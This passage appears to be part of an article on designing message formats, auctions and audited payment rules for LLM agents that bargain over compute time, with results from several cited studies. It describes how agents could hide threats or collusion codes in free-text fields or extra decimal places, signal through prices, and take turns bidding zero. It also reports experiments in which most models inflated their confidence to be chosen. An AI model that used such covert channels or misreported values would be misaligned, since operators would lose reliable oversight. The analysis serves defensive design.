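4. A lowers its share to 0.7 but moves the deadline to turn 6. The deadline can't change after the start, so the program returns the offer. A sends it again with the right deadline, as turn 3.
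5. B accepts the offer from turn 3. Its message has the number 4, which is next in order and meets the deadline. A gets 42 minutes and B gets 18.

This example limits the shares within a single offer, whereas Albayaydh and Zhao's own rule limits the sum of the two agents' latest requests to 1. Taken literally, that rule would block B's request for 0.5 after A has asked for 0.8. B could then ask for at most 0.2, which A has already offered, so the agents could never make conflicting offers.

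Another of their rules requires an agent to give a reason code if it makes its own offer worse for itself twice in a row. The rule is meant to catch confused agents, but it would also catch an agent that concedes in small steps, as bargainers usually do.

### What a valid message can hide

The program can detect a missing field, a wrong turn number or an impossible share, but not a false value in a valid field. If A has to give a reason code and chooses "job must finish tonight", the code passes whether or not the job can wait.

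The template for sealed-bid auctions has the same weakness. Each bidder first commits to its bid by submitting a coded fingerprint of it, then later reveals the bid, and the program checks that the two match. This prevents a bidder from changing its bid after committing, but an agent that values the hour at 80 and bids 40 from the start still passes the check.

A single free-text field also undoes most of the cap. If shares have two decimals, an offer can take 101 values, which is about 6.7 bits. An optional note of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can add up to 266 bits, about 40 times as much. The agents could use the note to threaten, invent rival offers or agree on a code.

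Designers can easily leave such a field open by accident. Albayaydh and Zhao's template requires a reason code but doesn't list the permitted codes, so an agent could write a sentence there. The template also doesn't limit the number of decimal places, and a share with ten of them can carry about 33 bits. The telephone companies in the US spectrum auctions needed only three digits to threaten each other. An operator can close both gaps with a fixed list of codes and a fixed number of decimal places.

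### Trials with and without structure

Albayaydh and Zhao tested their scheme on two small models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, pairing each with a copy of itself. The two agents divided two resources, 100 units of each. In the basic version, agent 1 valued the first resource at 2 per unit and the second at 1, while agent 2 had the opposite values. The total value is 400 if each agent takes the resource it values more, but an even split of both resources yields 300, or 75% of that. They ran each combination of model and format 30 times.

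| Model | Format | Runs with a deal | Efficiency of the deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% (about 97% after a manual check) | 75.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Typed | 100% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Typed and checked | 100% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Typed | 100% | 83.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Typed and checked | 100% | 82.8% |

The difference in agreement rates is weak evidence. Llama 3.1 8B appeared to fail in three free-text runs, but in two of them the agents had agreed and the software had missed it. Scout failed in two of 30 runs with free text and in none of 30 with typed messages. If two failures were distributed at random among those 60 runs, both would occur in the same format about half the time.

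The clearest gain is in the quality of Scout's deals, which improved by about seven percentage points with typed messages. The free-text agents also received no turn structure, so the instructions may explain part of this gain. Adding the checks made Llama 3.1 8B's results much less variable but didn't clearly raise the average for either model.

A third task, in which three agents had to agree on who would do which of five jobs, produced no usable comparison. The agents succeeded in only one of 24 runs before the experimenters reached their usage limit. The code also gave the agents the same strict format in every condition, so the task couldn't have shown whether structure helps.

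The auction is more informative about honesty. Three agents bid for one item under the second-price rule, and the agent with the highest value, 90, won in all 30 runs with each model. The winning bid was exactly 90 in every run with Scout but in only one run with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's bids ranged from 75 to 100 and averaged about 89, so many of them look like imprecision rather than strategic shading.

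Neither the outcome nor the message check reveals this difference, because any bid above the second-highest value of 65 wins at the same price. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that an operator has to compare bids with known values and repeat the test when it changes the model behind an agent. They didn't run the auction with free text, so it is unclear whether typed bids made either model more honest. The paper is an early draft and covers only two models from one family.

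### Checking claims against records

A program can catch some false statements by comparing them with a record. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a check for a game in which four to eight agents collect wood, sand and stone and take them to warehouses. Each agent sees only the area around it and can write to one teammate per round.

Each message has three parts. The software fills in the sender's position, load and plans, and attaches one observation from the available evidence. The language model then adds one short sentence. The program rejects messages with invented quantities, unfounded claims about a warehouse's capacity, or coordinates that the evidence doesn't support.

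When agents chose for themselves when and to whom to write, the four models tested scored 1.1 to 2.3 points higher out of 100 with this format and used 20% to 46% fewer tokens in their messages. Chu and colleagues didn't test the check separately from the format, so the gain may come from the shorter, more regular messages. The agents shared one goal and had no reason to lie.

A supported claim can still mislead if it is vague or out of date. In one game, an agent told a teammate that a nearby warehouse had room for sand. The teammate could see that there was no room, but it trusted the message and wasted a turn trying to unload.

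The processor's operator could use a similar check on factual claims, such as how long an agent's last ten jobs ran. It couldn't verify private values this way, such as what an hour is worth to an agent's team, because it has no record of them.

### Audits combined with payments

Some reports can't be checked when an agent sends them but can be checked later. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that each find a document and report how likely it is to be relevant. A platform then uses the documents with the highest reported likelihoods. Agents benefit when their documents are chosen, so they have reason to overstate how likely those documents are to be relevant.

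A common remedy is to reward accuracy, for example with a score of 1 − (r − y)², where r is the report and y is 1 if the document proves relevant and 0 if not. An agent with no other reward does best by reporting its true estimate. But suppose agent A believes its document is 60% likely to be relevant, agent B reports 70% for its own, and the platform will use only the document with the higher report. If A reports 71%, its expected score falls by 0.11², or about 0.012. If being chosen is worth 0.1 to A, it still gains by exaggerating.

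Zhou and colleagues' mechanism, Audited Pivot Scoring, changes the payments in four ways:

1. The platform deducts the benefit of being chosen, which is 0.1 here.
2. It charges the chosen agent for the value that the others lose. A would displace a document with a reported chance of 70%, so it would pay 0.7.
3. It audits a random sample of documents, including some it didn't choose. If A's chosen document proves relevant, A receives a credit of 1, so it expects 0.6.
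4. It pays the accuracy score to the agents it audits. If it audits one document in ten, it multiplies this score and the credit by ten, which keeps the average payment the same.

If A exaggerates, it now expects to lose 0.1 by taking B's place and another 0.012 on its accuracy score. Zhou and colleagues prove that an honest report is better for an agent than any other, whatever the other agents report, if agents care only about their average payoff in the current round and the platform knows exactly what being chosen is worth.

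In the main experiment, six agents competed for two places on each of 200 search queries. When agents were rewarded only for being chosen, they reported confidence about 22 percentage points higher than under a neutral request, and 95.8% of those that could gain a place by exaggerating did so. When the reward also included the accuracy score, 51.6% still did. Each agent reported only a single number, so a tight limit on what they could report did not prevent exaggeration.

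The experimenters then gave the models a tool that calculated the expected payoff of every possible report. They compared three payment rules, including a simpler one that only deducts the benefit and pays for accuracy.

| Payment rule | Average gap between report and original belief | Same choice as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score alone | 32.5 points | 0% |
| Benefit deducted, accuracy score | 0.7 points | 92.5% |
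| Audited Pivot Scoring | 1.4 points | 85.5% |

The simpler rule did better on both measures, so deducting the benefit may matter more than charging for displaced agents. But the full mechanism held up better in simulations with errors. When the platform misjudged the benefit by 5%, the full mechanism produced the right choice in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% for the simpler rule. Neither rule guards against collusion. The results depend on the tool, so they don't show that models would work out these incentives without it.

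Audits make payments riskier too. Checking one document in ten multiplied their variance by 15 to 30. Audits also require an outcome that someone can verify later, such as how long a job took.

### When a form is too narrow

The main argument for deliberately bounded agents is that a program can determine exactly what they have agreed to. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) points out that natural language brings back the ambiguity that formal agent languages were designed to avoid.

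In an example from Chu and colleagues, five agents with private calendars looked for a common meeting time. Four voted yes to a slot, but the fifth only repeated the time, so the software treated its vote as missing and the meeting failed. With typed proposals and yes-or-no votes, the agents agreed on that slot in the third round. Across 200 such tasks, the typed format raised success rates from 2–40%, depending on the model, to 42–64%.

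The argument for flexible language is that agents need to repair misunderstandings. Yuan and colleagues give the example of the request "Book a flight to Springfield", which a human travel agent would answer by asking which Springfield the customer means. An AI agent that can only accept or reject the request has to guess which one.

A protocol can allow repair without permitting free text in every message. In another of Chu and colleagues' tasks, two agents had to find out which of two authors had won more awards, and each held half of the records. With free text, the first agent found no awards for one author in its half and immediately gave the wrong answer. The typed protocol required it to ask a question first, and its partner supplied the missing awards. But the questions and answers still contained free text, so rivals could have used them to mislead each other.

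Flexible language can also help agents find trades that the designer didn't foresee. In Albayaydh and Zhao's trade, suppose each agent starts with half of each resource, which is worth 150 to it. If the form had a field for only the first resource, one agent could gain only at the other's expense, and they would stay at 75% efficiency. If they could exchange one resource for the other, both could get 200. The typed agents could propose this because the form covered both resources, so the result doesn't show that forms work when nobody knows in advance what the agents might want to trade.

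### Choosing caps for the processor

Suppose the operator can charge agents A and B in credits but doesn't know how their values are distributed. It first has to choose whether to ask them for a yes-or-no answer or a number. The one-bit auction loses 2.8% of the attainable value even if the operator sets the thresholds correctly, while a second-price auction with whole-number bids from 0 to 100 loses almost nothing.

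Imprecise numerical bids still do better than one-bit bids. Suppose each agent's number differs from its true value by a random error with a standard deviation of 5.4 credits (0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1), as with Llama 3.1 8B. If the two errors differ by g, the hour can go to the wrong agent only when the values are less than g apart. When values are spread evenly over the scale, the average loss is about g²/2. The average of g² is 2 × 0.054², so the expected loss is about 0.003, or 0.4% of the attainable 0.667. The same errors would raise the loss in the one-bit auction to about 3.1%, so the operator should ask for numbers.

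The next choice is what the numbers should cover. B's team can wait until morning with some loss, so suppose that tomorrow's hour is worth 50 credits to it. A's job has to finish tonight. If the form covers only tonight, B has to guess what to bid. Tonight's hour is worth 60 credits to B if it can't get tomorrow's, but only 10 if it is sure to get tomorrow's for free. A second field removes the guess:

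| | Tonight's hour | Tomorrow's hour |
|---|---|---|
| A's report | 80 | 0 |
| B's report | 60 | 50 |

Each agent needs only one hour, so the best assignment gives A tonight's and B tomorrow's, for a total of 130 credits. Under the VCG mechanism, A pays 10, because B would have had an hour worth 60 without A and now has one worth 50. B pays nothing, because A would get tonight's hour anyway. If B took tonight's hour by reporting 100 and 0, it would pay 80 for an hour it values at 60. Honest reporting is a dominant strategy for both.

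The operator can then set the remaining limits:

- **Size:** two whole numbers from 0 to 100, which carry about 13.3 bits. The form has no notes, reason codes or decimals.
- **Rounds:** one, with both agents reporting at the same time. A missing report counts as two zeros.
- **Questions:** agents can choose from a short list, such as "Which hours does this cover?" They send questions only to the operator, which gives both agents the same answer.
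- **Bills:** one total per week. With daily bills, an agent could use its losing bid to send its rival a signal through the price.

Before using the form, the operator should give the agents known values and compare their reports with those values. The operator should also watch for agents that take turns reporting zeros to avoid paying, which they could coordinate because they can still see who gets each hour.

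If the operator can't charge credits, the numbers will be worthless, so it would be better to let each agent send only "urgent" or "routine", with a quota on "urgent".
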